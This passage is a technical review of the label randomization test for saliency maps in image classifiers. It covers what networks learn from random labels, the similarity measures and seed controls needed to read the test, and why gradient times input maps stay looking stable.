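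### Shared patterns in randomly labelled images

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested whether deep networks fit random data example by example. They trained a perceptron on MNIST for one epoch from each of 100 different starting points and counted how often the network misclassified each of 1,000 examples. If all examples were equally hard, the counts would vary only as much as repeated coin flips do. The counts varied that little when noise replaced the images. With true labels they varied much more, because some digits were reliably easy and others reliably hard.

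When real images had random labels, the differences in how easily the network fit each example were much smaller than with true labels but larger than chance would produce. Arpit and colleagues take this as a sign that the network used some shared patterns. For instance, a digit might be easier to fit if it has the same random label as several similar-looking digits. Filters in the first layer of a convolutional network trained on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images also showed visible structure.

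Arpit and colleagues are best known for finding that networks learn simple patterns before they memorize. In that experiment, they randomized only 20 to 80 per cent of the labels, and accuracy on validation images peaked before the network had fitted its training set. The early gain came from the labels that were still correct, so the result doesn't show that a network trained on fully permuted labels recognizes the classes at some stage of training.

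They also searched for altered versions of each validation image that the network would classify differently, changing no pixel by more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 255. They found such versions for many more images when the network had trained on random labels or random inputs. The boundaries between that network's predicted classes therefore pass close to more images, so the gradients shown in a gradient map may describe the class score over a shorter distance than they would for a network trained on true labels.

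### How the first layer comes to match the images

*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) proves that training on random labels makes first-layer weights reflect the statistics of the images. The result concerns principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the data vary without correlation. For small image patches, one such direction might be overall brightness and another a change from light to dark.

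The proof uses symmetry. It assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean zero, that the starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, and that the labels are independent of the inputs. It then reflects every input along one principal component, which flips the sign of the input's value on that component, and reflects every starting weight vector the same way. The reflected inputs and weights are exactly as probable as the originals. This step needs random labels because, with true labels, the reflection would pair labels with the wrong kind of image.

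The first layer uses an input $x$ only through its inner products $\langle w, x \rangle$ with the weight vectors, and reflecting both the input and the weight vectors leaves these products unchanged. The network therefore computes the same outputs and loss, and each step of gradient descent produces the reflection of the weights it would otherwise have produced. So after any number of steps, a weight vector $w$ and its reflection $Rw$ are still equally probable.

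Let $v_i$ be the principal component that the reflection flips and $v_j$ any other. The components of the trained weights along the two directions then satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\langle w, v_i\rangle\langle w, v_j\rangle\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\langle Rw, v_i\rangle\langle Rw, v_j\rangle\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\langle w, v_i\rangle\langle w, v_j\rangle\big]$$

The covariance between the weights' components along any two different principal components of the data equals its own negative, so it is zero. The weights therefore have the same principal components as the data, which Maennel and colleagues call alignment.

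Least squares gives the same pattern, since $(X^\top X)^{-1}$ and $X^\top X$ have the same principal components. In least squares, the spread of the weights along a component with standard deviation $\sigma$ is about $s/(\sigma\sqrt{n})$, so it always falls as $\sigma$ rises. In a two-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, Maennel and colleagues found that the spread first rose with $\sigma$ and then fell. They suggest, without a formal argument, that components with more variance produce larger gradients and so move the weights further, but that training limits the strongest components, which would otherwise dominate the rest.

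Real images are not normally distributed and their patches overlap, so alignment is only approximate in practice. Alignment was still clearly visible in the experiments, and it also appeared with true labels. Maennel and colleagues explain that a 3-by-3-pixel patch contains almost no information about the image's class, so even true labels are nearly random for the first layer.

The alignment theorem is stated to apply to Adam, among other optimizers, but its proof doesn't cover Adam. Adam scales each weight's step by that weight's own past gradients, so its steps depend on the coordinate axes, and a reflection along a principal component would not generally carry over from one step to the next. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee exact alignment for the networks that Adebayo and colleagues trained with Adam.

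Alignment also doesn't determine what individual filters look like, since two networks can have filters with the same covariance without sharing a single filter. Maennel and colleagues could not see alignment in single filters, so they pooled the filters of 70 networks trained on random labels to make it visible.

### Faster training after random labels

Alignment can speed up later training. Maennel and colleagues trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels from five classes, then on 25,000 other images. The network learned the second set faster than one that started from random weights, whether the new images had true or random labels. Training tends to enlarge weights, which can also speed up later learning, so before the second phase they scaled each layer's weights back to their original size. The network still learned faster, but its final test accuracy with true labels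 was lower than without the first phase.

To find the source of the gain, they replaced the first-layer filters of a simple convolutional network with fresh random ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance. Almost the whole gain survived, so it came from the covariance and not from the particular filters. They then skipped the random-label training altogether and computed starting weights from the principal components of the images, one layer after another. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with each layer they set in this way:

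| Convolutional layers set from image statistics | Test accuracy after 100 steps | Test accuracy after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 53% |
| First | 33% | 55% |
| First two | 37% | 56% |
| All three | 40% | 56% |

With all three layers set, the network performed as well as one that reused three layers from a network trained on random labels. In this small network, the convolutional layers apparently gained only a summary of the images from random-label training, and that summary required no labels.

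The later layers can hide the benefit of pretraining on random labels. With 50 random classes instead of five, and slightly larger starting weights, a pretrained VGG16 learned the new images more slowly than a freshly initialized one. Many of its ReLUs, especially in later layers, had become so specialized that they stopped responding to most images once the task changed, reducing the network's usable capacity. Widening a layer reduced the problem in a smaller network.

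Across more than 3,000 training runs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, training on random labels often sped up later learning. In one of the two ImageNet series, however, only ResNet18 benefited. Maennel and colleagues had not scaled its weights back down, so larger weights might explain part of that gain.

### Data augmentation and the last layers

Maennel and colleagues left out data augmentation because it gives the network a weak form of supervision. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* shows how much augmentation can add to what a network learns. In that paper, Anagnostidis and colleagues trained networks on random labels, with and without augmentation, until the networks fitted every training label. To test whether the features still carried information about the true classes, they found the 20 training images with the most similar features to each test image and predicted its class by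 a vote of those images' true labels. This procedure is a probe, a simple classifier that uses a network's internal features without changing the network.

Without augmentation, training on random labels made a ResNet18's features worse than those of an untrained one. On CIFAR-10, training lowered the probe's accuracy from 36.9 to 34.3 per cent after the first of the network's four stages, and from 36.2 to 14.9 per cent after the fourth. In the final layer, accuracy fell to 10.5 per cent, which is about chance. The early layers thus kept most of the information that random weights had passed on, and the later layers discarded it.

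Augmentation reversed the result. The table shows the probe's accuracy on the features that enter the last layers of ResNet18:

| Data | Untrained | Random labels | Random labels with augmentation | True labels with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.6% | 12.4% | 76.2% | 91.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.6% | 5.0% | 42.7% | 68.2% |
| TinyImageNet | 4.6% | 2.4% | 33.4% | 46.6% |

In the augmented networks, only the last layers fitted the random labels. A probe trained to predict the random labels, instead of the true ones, from the features of earlier layers did no better than chance.

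Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute this to the network's limited capacity. Cropping, flipping and recolouring turn each image into so many versions that the network can't store a label for each one. But it can learn features that barely change between versions of the same image and then memorize one label per image. These features also happen to separate the classes well. The probe's accuracy rose with the number of versions per image, which supports this explanation.

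They also tested whether the versions only needed to show the same kind of object. For each of 1,000 images, they replaced the altered copies with different photographs of the same true class and gave them all the image's random label. The probe reached only 12.4 per cent, compared with 54.7 per cent for ordinary augmentation of the same number of images, so the useful signal came from the close resemblance between altered copies of one image.

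The choice of augmentation therefore affects the label randomization test. A random-label network trained with strong augmentation may share many features with the true-label network, even though its labels contain no information about the classes. The effect takes many epochs to appear. In one of the CIFAR-10 runs, neither the training loss nor the probe's accuracy improved for about 3,000 epochs.

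### Information about the true classes

In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) found that networks can retain a lot of information about the true classes even without augmentation. For each layer of a trained network, they collected the features of all training images in a class and used principal components to find a subspace that covered 99 per cent of their variance. Their probe assigned each test image to the class whose subspace made the smallest angle with the image's features.

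When they built the probe from the true labels, it did far better than the random-label networks themselves:

| Network and data | Training accuracy, random labels | Network's test accuracy | Probe's test accuracy, selected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 100% | 9.8% | 95% |
| Convolutional network, Fashion MNIST | 83.1% | 10.1% | 69% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 97.9% | 1.0% | 4% |

The Fashion MNIST network falls short of the 95 per cent threshold, so its figure reflects incomplete memorization. As a control, Ketha and Ramaswamy applied the probe to untrained networks. In every model they tested, at least one layer of the memorizing network did better than the untrained version, which suggests that training on random labels had improved the features in at least part of the network.

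On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Anagnostidis and colleagues found no improvement in any layer they reported when they trained without augmentation. The two groups used different probes and mostly different architectures, and the data probably matter too. Handwritten digits are easy to tell apart even from raw pixels, so a network has to distort them a lot before a probe fails. For CIFAR-100, the results are close, at 4 per cent for AlexNet and 5 per cent for ResNet18.

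A probe trained on the true labels shows what information a layer contains, but not whether the network's output depends on it. The MNIST perceptron scores only 9.8 per cent on test images, so its final layer evidently uses the features differently from the probe. A saliency map concerns the output, so a method could correctly give very different maps for two networks even if the layers of both contain the digit's identity.

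A network trained on true labels also learns features specific to individual training images, though it needs them less than a network trained on random labels does. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* reports that a single extra layer could predict around 70 per cent of a set of random labels from the features of a vision transformer trained on correct ImageNet labels.

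### Predictions on unseen images

Saliency maps in the label randomization test usually explain test images, which neither network has seen. Attri and Guth examined what memorizing networks do with such images. They trained 20 convolutional networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with their true labels and another 20 with one fixed set of random labels. Within each group, the networks differed only in their starting weights. For each image, Attri and Guth measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence

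$$\text{JSD} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{H(p_1) + H(p_2) + \dots + H(p_M)}{M}$$

where $p_m$ holds the class probabilities from network $m$, $\bar{p}$ is their average over the $M$ networks, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The divergence is zero when all networks give the same probabilities. It is highest when each network is certain of its answer but the answers spread evenly over the classes, because then $H(\bar{p})$ is at its maximum and the other terms are zero.

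Disagreement between networks trained on true labels stayed low on both training and test images. Networks trained on random labels eventually agreed almost perfectly on the training images, but they disagreed more on test images as their confidence grew. They had all memorized the same labels, so their starting weights determined their predictions for new images.

The disagreement was slightly lower than it would be among equally confident networks that picked their classes independently. Networks trained on random pixels disagreed at very close to that reference level. The gap may mean that real images lead memorizing networks to somewhat similar answers, although Attri and Guth describe the comparison without testing it statistically.

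They also asked whether networks memorize each example separately, like entries in a lookup table. If so, the number of times a network must see an example before it has learned the label should not depend on how many other examples there are. Instead it fell as the training set grew, roughly following

$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}$$

where $t_{95}$ is the number of epochs needed for 95 per cent training accuracy and $n$ the number of images. The earlier estimates of about 35 epochs for random labels and 10 for true ones are the values of $a$, the limit for very large training sets (34.7 and 10.3), while $b$ was between 72,000 and 78,000 in both cases. With $b$ at 75,000, the formula gives about 59 epochs for 3,125 randomly labelled images and 36 for 50,000.

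Learning one arbitrary label therefore seems to help with learning others. The shared structure of natural images can't fully explain this, because the limit for random pixels was similar, at 29.4, and the number of epochs fell there too. Part of the effect may come from the fixed batch size, which gave larger training sets more weight updates per epoch. Each estimate rests on single training runs. The effect is also not universal, since Arpit and colleagues had found that perceptrons trained on noise inputs needed more epochs as the training set grew.

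Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, trained groups of five networks on CIFAR-10 with either the true labels or one shared set of random labels. They compared the networks layer by layer, using a measure unaffected by how each network arranges the same information among its units. In early layers, the networks were equally similar whichever labels they were trained on. In later layers, true-label networks resembled each other much more than random-label networks did. Gu and Tresp (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*.

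In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) found that early layers also learn similar features when networks are trained on different datasets, but later layers do not.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks (2026)* reports that in the inner layers of networks trained on true labels, the weight matrices had low effective rank, meaning that they responded strongly to only a few combinations of their inputs. With random labels, the rank was much higher. Neighbouring layers also came to use matching directions during training. This match lasted with true labels but disappeared with random labels as training continued.

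### How different the maps should be

The gradient map shows how these findings combine. By the chain rule, it is a weighted sum of first-layer weight vectors:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x} = \delta_1 w_1 + \delta_2 w_2 + \dots + \delta_K w_K$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight vector of first-layer unit $k$, and $\delta_k$ is the signal backpropagated to it from later layers. In a convolutional network, each unit is a filter at one position in the image. If the first layers of the two networks have similar statistics, the vectors $w_k$ give both maps a similar fine texture, such as edges of a certain width. The signals $\delta_k$ determine the map's strength and sign at each position in the image. They depend on the later layers, where the networks differ most.

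A correct gradient map can keep its fine texture after label randomization while its regions and signs change. The maps from the true-label and random-label networks overlap more when both networks start from the same weights or are trained with strong augmentation. Different random-label networks should also produce different maps of the same test image, so a comparison with only one of them depends partly on its random starting weights.

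Two models' maps can also be similar when the models have learned nothing in common. In the least-squares example with feature variances of 1 and 0.01, suppose both features contribute equally to the true labels, with weights of 0.5 and 5. A model fitted to permuted labels has weights with typical sizes of 0.1 and 1. The second feature has the larger absolute weight in the true-label model and in about 94 per cent of the random-label models. Each map is exactly right about its own model, and only the signs, which agree for a given feature half of the time, show that the second model's labels were random.

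## Computing the maps and comparing them

### Choosing the images

Once both networks have fitted their labels, the researcher chooses which images to explain. On a training image, the random-label network outputs the label it memorized, so the map explains a definite decision. On an unseen image, its output depends on its starting weights, so part of the difference between the two maps comes from those weights rather than the labels. Adebayo and colleagues, Thomas and colleagues, and *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* nevertheless used test images. An argument for this choice is that people mostly read saliency maps of new images.

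Training images have a drawback too. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) argue in *How Good is your Explanation?* that two networks that have both overfitted an image may trivially produce the same explanation of it. They therefore compared networks trained on different parts of a dataset and counted only pairs in which one network had never seen the image. Such trivial agreement is less likely in the label randomization test, because the two networks have usually fitted different labels to the image.

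After the labels are permuted, some training images still have their original label, about 5,000 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10. These images are useful for comparing maps because both networks predict the same correct label with high confidence. The true-label network does so largely because it recognizes the class, and the random-label network because it memorized the label. A difference between their maps on these images therefore can't come from a difference in their predictions.

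### Choosing the class to explain

An attribution method explains the score of one class, and for most images the two networks predict different classes. Thomas and colleagues always explained the true class, which was the mental state the person was in during the scan, so that the explained output was the same in both networks. However, the random-label network may give that class a low score, and Grad-CAM keeps only the regions that raise the score. If no region does, the map is blank and its correlation with any other map is undefined. A report of the test should then state how many images were excluded.

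Explaining the class each network predicts shows what led to its output, but the two maps being compared may then explain different classes. Consider again a two-class network with opposite scores, where switching the class reverses the sign of the gradient map. Suppose a method's maps for a fixed class have a correlation of 0.8 between the true-label and random-label networks. The networks predict different classes for about half of the unseen images, and on those the correlation becomes −0.8. The average is then about zero, so the method seems highly sensitive to the labels even though its maps for any given class hardly changed.

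For a training image, the researcher can also explain the assigned label. Once the network has memorized its labels, the assigned label is also the predicted class, so this choice has the same drawback, except for images whose labels the permutation left unchanged.

### Scale and sign

Adebayo and colleagues scaled every map to the range from −1 to 1. Dividing by the largest absolute score keeps the scores in this range and leaves zero at zero. Stretching the lowest score to −1 and the highest to 1 can move zero, so scores of −1, 0 and 3 become −1, −0.5 and 1. If the researcher then takes absolute values, the pixel that had no effect gets 0.5 and the weakly negative pixel ties with the strongest. Both methods also discard the overall size of the scores. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that scaling hides the completeness of Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to a change in the network's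 output.

Two maps can be compared with or without the signs of their values. For example, the four-pixel maps $(4, -3, 2, -1)$ and $(4, 3, -2, -1)$ have identical absolute values, but the second pixel has switched from lowering the score to raising it, and the third has done the reverse. The signed comparison detects these switches, while the unsigned one measures whether a viewer of a single-colour heatmap would see the same pattern. Adebayo and colleagues report both.

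*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* uses a third treatment, which compares one map with both the other map and its negative and keeps the higher similarity. A map and its exact negative then count as identical, while the two maps above do not. For a correlation, this is the same as taking the absolute value of the result, as Fel and colleagues also do. The absolute value can't be negative, so its average for unrelated maps is no longer zero. With $n$ independent pixels, the average is about $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.03 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

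### Four measures of similarity

Spearman rank correlation compares the order of the pixels. Each map's pixels receive ranks from lowest to highest score, and if $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\,(d_1^2 + d_2^2 + \dots + d_n^2)}{n(n^2-1)}$$

In the four-pixel example, the signed ranks are $(4, 1, 3, 2)$ and $(4, 3, 1, 2)$, the squared differences add up to 8, and $\rho = 1 - 48/60 = 0.2$. The unsigned correlation is 1. Fel and colleagues chose Spearman correlation after testing several candidates with two checks, one on spatial correlation and one with noise, but they call the choice of measure an open problem.

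The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two maps, 5 pixels wide in the 2018 paper, and averages over all window positions. For windows $a$ and $b$ with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$,

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

Identical windows score 1. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, but they also strongly affect the score in flat regions. At the usual setting, $c_2$ is 0.0036 for maps that run from −1 to 1. Two unrelated windows with means of zero and variances of 0.0001 then score $0.0036/0.0038$, or 0.95. One extreme pixel can compress the rest of a scaled map to such small values, so two unrelated maps can have a high SSIM because both are close to zero almost everywhere.

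The third measure uses histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), where "gradient" means the change in a map's values from pixel to pixel. Adebayo and colleagues divided each map into cells of 16 by 16 pixels. Each cell's histogram records how strongly the values change in each direction, and the measure is the Pearson correlation between the two maps' histograms. The common version of HOG treats opposite directions as one, so a map and its negative have the same histograms.

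Thomas and colleagues used mutual information, the amount that one map's scores reveal about the other's. For discrete scores with joint distribution $P(x,y)$ it is

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}$$

Thomas and colleagues chose mutual information because two brain maps may be related nonlinearly. They estimated it from the distances between each point and its three nearest neighbours because saliency scores are continuous. Mutual information is zero for independent scores and has no fixed upper limit, which makes single values hard to interpret. Reversing the sign of one map does not change it. For normally distributed scores with correlation $r$, it equals $-\tfrac12\ln(1-r^2)$, which is 0.14 when $r$ is 0.5 or −0.5.

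Unlike Spearman correlation and mutual information, SSIM and HOG depend on which pixels are neighbours. Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet maps, because they consider the structure of MNIST and Fashion MNIST images somewhat artificial. They ran the label randomization test only on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, so the test's published numbers are Spearman correlations.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares the calculations behind the maps. It describes a backward pass as a probability distribution over paths through the network and measures the distance between two such distributions. In the model parameter randomization test, this distance separated trained from randomized weights even where the maps looked alike. It would be difficult to use in the label randomization test. Two networks trained from different starting weights have no matching hidden units,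 so their paths would probably differ greatly whatever the labels. Users also see only the map, so a difference in paths that doesn't change the map doesn't help them interpret it.

### Calibration against random masks

To find out what a low value looks like, Adebayo and colleagues computed maps for 50 ImageNet validation images and compared them with masks of random numbers. They also compared random masks with each other. The averages were close to zero:

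| Pair compared | Spearman, signed | Spearman, absolute | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map and Gaussian mask | −0.0005 | 0.0003 | −0.0016 | 0.0003 |
| Integrated Gradients map and Gaussian mask | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 0.0048 | 0.0002 |
| Gradient times input map and Gaussian mask | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | −0.0024 | 0.0002 |
| Two uniform masks | 0.0002 | −0.0015 | 0.0780 | 0.0008 |
| Two Gaussian masks | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | −0.0013 | 0.0002 |

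The correlation between two unrelated lists of $n$ independent numbers has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. This is 0.003 for an ImageNet map with an independent value at every pixel and 0.07 for the 196 cells of a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM grid, so correlations between coarse maps vary more by chance. In both cases, a correlation of 0.3 is far higher than independent noise would produce. But saliency maps are unlikely to resemble independent noise, because two maps of the same photograph can share its edges and empty areas, and two networks of the same architecture process it in similar ways.

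Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, used a more realistic similarity floor for the model parameter randomization test. For each method, they set the floor to the average SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network, reasoning that randomizing the weights should change a map at least as much as switching to a different image.

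The random masks also provide no upper reference point for similarity. If the maps from the true-label and random-label networks have a similarity of 0.3, randomizing the labels may have reduced it from 0.9, or maps from two networks trained on the true labels may also reach only 0.3. Only a seed control, which compares two networks trained on the same labels from different starting weights, can distinguish these cases.

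### The comparisons a test needs

A complete test measures the similarity between a true-label and a random-label network, between two true-label networks, between two random-label networks trained on the same permuted labels, and between maps that should be unrelated. The numbers in this table are invented to show how to read the results together:

| Method | True and random labels | True labels, two seeds | Random labels, two seeds | Different images | Reading |
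|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.10 | No label sensitivity |
| B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | Cannot be judged |
| C | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.10 | Labels change the maps, and each set of labels gives stable maps |
| D | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.10 | Labels change the maps, and random labels give unstable ones |

Changing the labels alters method A's maps no more than changing the seed does. Retraining the network on the same labels changes method B's maps as much as randomizing the labels does, so its similarity of 0.05, which looks like a clear pass, is not evidence that the maps depend on the labels. For unseen images, D is a more likely pattern than C, because the random-label networks make different predictions from one another on those images.

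The starting weights have to be handled the same way in every comparison. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, trained 200 Fashion MNIST networks that differed only in their seeds and another 200 that shared a seed but each left out one training image. Gradient maps of the same image had an average Pearson correlation of 0.61 between networks in the first group and 0.89 between networks in the second. If the true-label and random-label networks start from the same weights but the control networks don't, the shared start can make the true-label and random-label maps more similar and hide a real effect of the labels.

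The test needs more than one pair of networks, however many images are compared. The box plot of Spearman correlations in *Visual Explanations via Iterated Integrated Attributions* shows variation between images, but a second random-label network might shift the whole box. Five networks of each kind give 25 true–random pairs and 10 seed pairs within each group. Pairs that share a network are not independent, so a significance test should shuffle networks between the two groups rather than shuffle pairs. Ten networks can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. Thomas and colleagues trained ten true-label networks and one random-label network per dataset, which allows only 11 arrangements and a p-value no lower than 0.09.

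### Published seed controls

Researchers have measured how much maps change with the seed, though mostly in studies without a label randomization test. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained networks to make nine diagnoses from electrocardiograms, using ten seeds per diagnosis. They smoothed the maps and correlated them across seeds. Arun and colleagues compared two networks trained separately on chest X-rays, both starting from ImageNet weights. Sigut and colleagues correlated the maps of glaucoma networks trained on different parts of their data, so both the training images and the chance elements of training varied.

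| Study | Data | Measure | Similarity between retrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | Fashion MNIST | SSIM | 0.25 (gradient) |
| Black and colleagues | Bowel tissue images | SSIM | 0.82 (gradient) |
| Arun and colleagues | Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | SSIM | 0.18 (SmoothGrad) to 0.64 (XRAI) |
| Arun and colleagues | Chest X-rays, pneumonia | SSIM | 0.27 (SmoothGrad) to 0.84 (XRAI) |
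| Arends and colleagues | Electrocardiograms | Pearson | 0.29 (Guided Grad-CAM) to 0.82 (SmoothGrad) |
| Sigut and colleagues | Eye photographs, VGG19 and InceptionV3 | Correlation | Medians mostly 0 to 0.25 |

SmoothGrad is the least repeatable method on the X-rays and the most repeatable on the electrocardiograms. The measures and data differ, but the reversal is reason enough not to use a seed control from another study.

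Black and colleagues also compared maps of different images from a single network. On Fashion MNIST these had an SSIM of 0.50, twice the value for the same image across seeds. On the tissue images they had an SSIM of 0.18, which is lower than the value for the same image across seeds, as is usual. Arun and colleagues judged repeatability against a fixed SSIM of 0.5, the midpoint between 0 and 1, but on Fashion MNIST even maps of different images reach that value.

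A low seed control doesn't mean that the attribution method is wrong, because a correct gradient map can change completely between two equally good networks. Black and colleagues prove that two classifiers can make the same predictions everywhere and still have unrelated gradients almost everywhere. They start with a two-class classifier and any bounded, continuous function $g$ that has a gradient almost everywhere. Within each region where the classifier predicts one class, they add a constant to $g$ so that the result has the sign of that class. Adding a constant leaves the gradient unchanged, so the new classifier makes the same predictions as the original but has the gradients of $g$, except in a thin strip along the boundaries between regions.

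In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) measured the effect of the seed by comparing maps from pairs of identically built MNIST networks with different seeds. They computed the maps with SHAP, which estimates each feature's average contribution over many combinations of the other features. They then trained a logistic regression to tell which network a map came from, and its accuracy was 97.3 to 97.9 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Statistical tests for a difference between the maps gave p-values of zero for every pair of different networks, but they note that such p-values don't measure how different the maps are. In the label randomization test, maps from almost any two networks would likewise differ significantly, including two trained on the same labels.

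*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), a short paper on pneumonia X-rays by the same group as the chest X-ray work above, comes closest to combining both comparisons. It reports a label randomization experiment and a comparison of two independently trained networks. It correlates the maps from the two trained networks with each other, but for label randomization it compares the maps' Dice scores, which measure how well each map overlaps with boxes drawn around the disease. The two results are therefore not on the same scale. An unchanged Dice score also doesn't imply an unchanged map, because two maps that cover opposite halves of a box can have equal scores.

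### Why gradient times input looks stable

For methods that multiply by the input, even a baseline from different images underestimates how similar two unrelated maps of the same image can be. Adebayo and colleagues showed this by replacing the gradient with two independent random vectors $u$ and $v$, multiplying each by the same image $x$, and comparing the products. The structure of the image dominated both products, especially in images with many zeros.

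The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let $x$ be the value of a randomly chosen pixel, and let $u$ and $v$ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1 that are also independent of $x$. The signed products are uncorrelated:

$$\text{Cov}(xu, xv) = \mathbb{E}[x^2]\,\mathbb{E}[u]\,\mathbb{E}[v] - \mathbb{E}[xu]\,\mathbb{E}[xv] = 0$$

For absolute values, the means no longer vanish, because $\mathbb{E}|u| = \sqrt{2/\pi}$. The covariance and variance become

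$$\text{Cov}(|xu|, |xv|) = \tfrac{2}{\pi}\mathbb{E}[x^2] - \tfrac{2}{\pi}(\mathbb{E}|x|)^2 = \tfrac{2}{\pi}\text{Var}|x|, \qquad \text{Var}|xu| = \mathbb{E}[x^2] - \tfrac{2}{\pi}(\mathbb{E}|x|)^2$$

and their ratio is the Pearson correlation:

$$r = \frac{\tfrac{2}{\pi}\,\text{Var}|x|}{\mathbb{E}[x^2] - \tfrac{2}{\pi}(\mathbb{E}|x|)^2}$$

In an image with 80 per cent of its pixels at 0 and 20 per cent at 1, roughly like an MNIST digit, $\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}|x|$ are both 0.2 and $\text{Var}|x|$ is 0.16. The correlation is $0.102/0.175$, or about 0.58, even though the two "gradients" are unrelated. With uniform random numbers, which Adebayo and colleagues also tried, $2/\pi$ becomes $3/4$ and the correlation rises to 0.71.

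Spearman correlation, which Adebayo and colleagues used for the label randomization test, is affected far more. The black pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps, and only the order within the brightest fifth is random. If a share $q$ of the pixels is nonzero, the rank correlation of the absolute products is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{q^2}{3(1-q)}}$$

which is 0.98 for $q = 0.2$. An unsigned Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the true-label and random-label networks would thus be no higher than random gradients produce. The floor for gradient times input has to come from the same image multiplied by random gradients. The 2018 calibration left its random masks unmultiplied, which is why it gave 0.001 for this method.

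The correlation also depends on how the image is coded. Shifting and rescaling the same pixels to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, a common step before training, turns black into −0.5 and white into 2. The Pearson correlation of the absolute products then drops from 0.58 to 0.39.

Experiments with trained networks agree with the calculation. Gupta and Arora show that the digit 3 is still visible in a gradient times input map from a network trained on permuted labels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compares Integrated Gradients maps for a network trained on random labels, with and without the final multiplication by the input. The maps kept the structure of the image when the multiplication was included and looked random when it was left out.

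## Results of the test on images, brain scans and other data

### The 2018 experiments

Adebayo and colleagues ran the label randomization test on two small networks, using MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The convolutional network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters of 5 by 5 pixels. Each is followed by a pooling step that shrinks the grid, and a layer of 1,024 units then leads to the ten class scores. The multilayer perceptron has hidden layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units. On MNIST with true labels, the convolutional network reached 99.2 per cent test accuracy and the perceptron 98.7 per cent. Adebayo and colleagues don't report separate accuracies for Fashion MNIST. The perceptron has about 5.7 million weights, or 95 for each of the 60,000 MNIST training images, which gave it ample capacity to memorize permuted labels.

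They describe the maps mostly in words, using a handwritten 0 from the MNIST test set as the main example. The table lists these descriptions beside their results from the model parameter randomization test.

| Method | Permuted labels | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Substantial change | Clear change |
| SmoothGrad | Substantial change | No separate description |
| Grad-CAM | Change, with more disconnected regions | Clear change |
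| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, digit stays visible | Signs change, object stays visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | Visible change, but plausible strokes remain | No change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No separate description | No change |

For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, many scores changed sign when the network was trained on random labels, but the digit still stood out against the blank background. Fashion MNIST gave similar results. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst who looked only at such a map could mistake it for a legitimate explanation.

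When the network had learned from random labels, Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit in the coloured maps, not just its outline. A viewer would probably read this as evidence for the digit, although the network had learned nothing true about digits.

Adebayo and colleagues published their Spearman correlations as bar charts without the numbers. They do not describe comparing networks trained on the same labels from different starting weights, so an unknown part of each change comes from retraining alone. This matters most for the gradient, whose maps changed most clearly.

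Adebayo and colleagues write in their abstract that some methods are "independent both of the model and of the data generating process". This is a stronger claim about the labels than their results support. If a method's maps were independent of the labels, permuting the labels would change the maps no more than retraining on the same labels does, and nobody made that comparison. The parameter test is the only one in which Adebayo and colleagues saw maps that did not change at all. It is also the only test they ran on ImageNet, so they have no evidence about how permuted labels affect maps of natural photographs.

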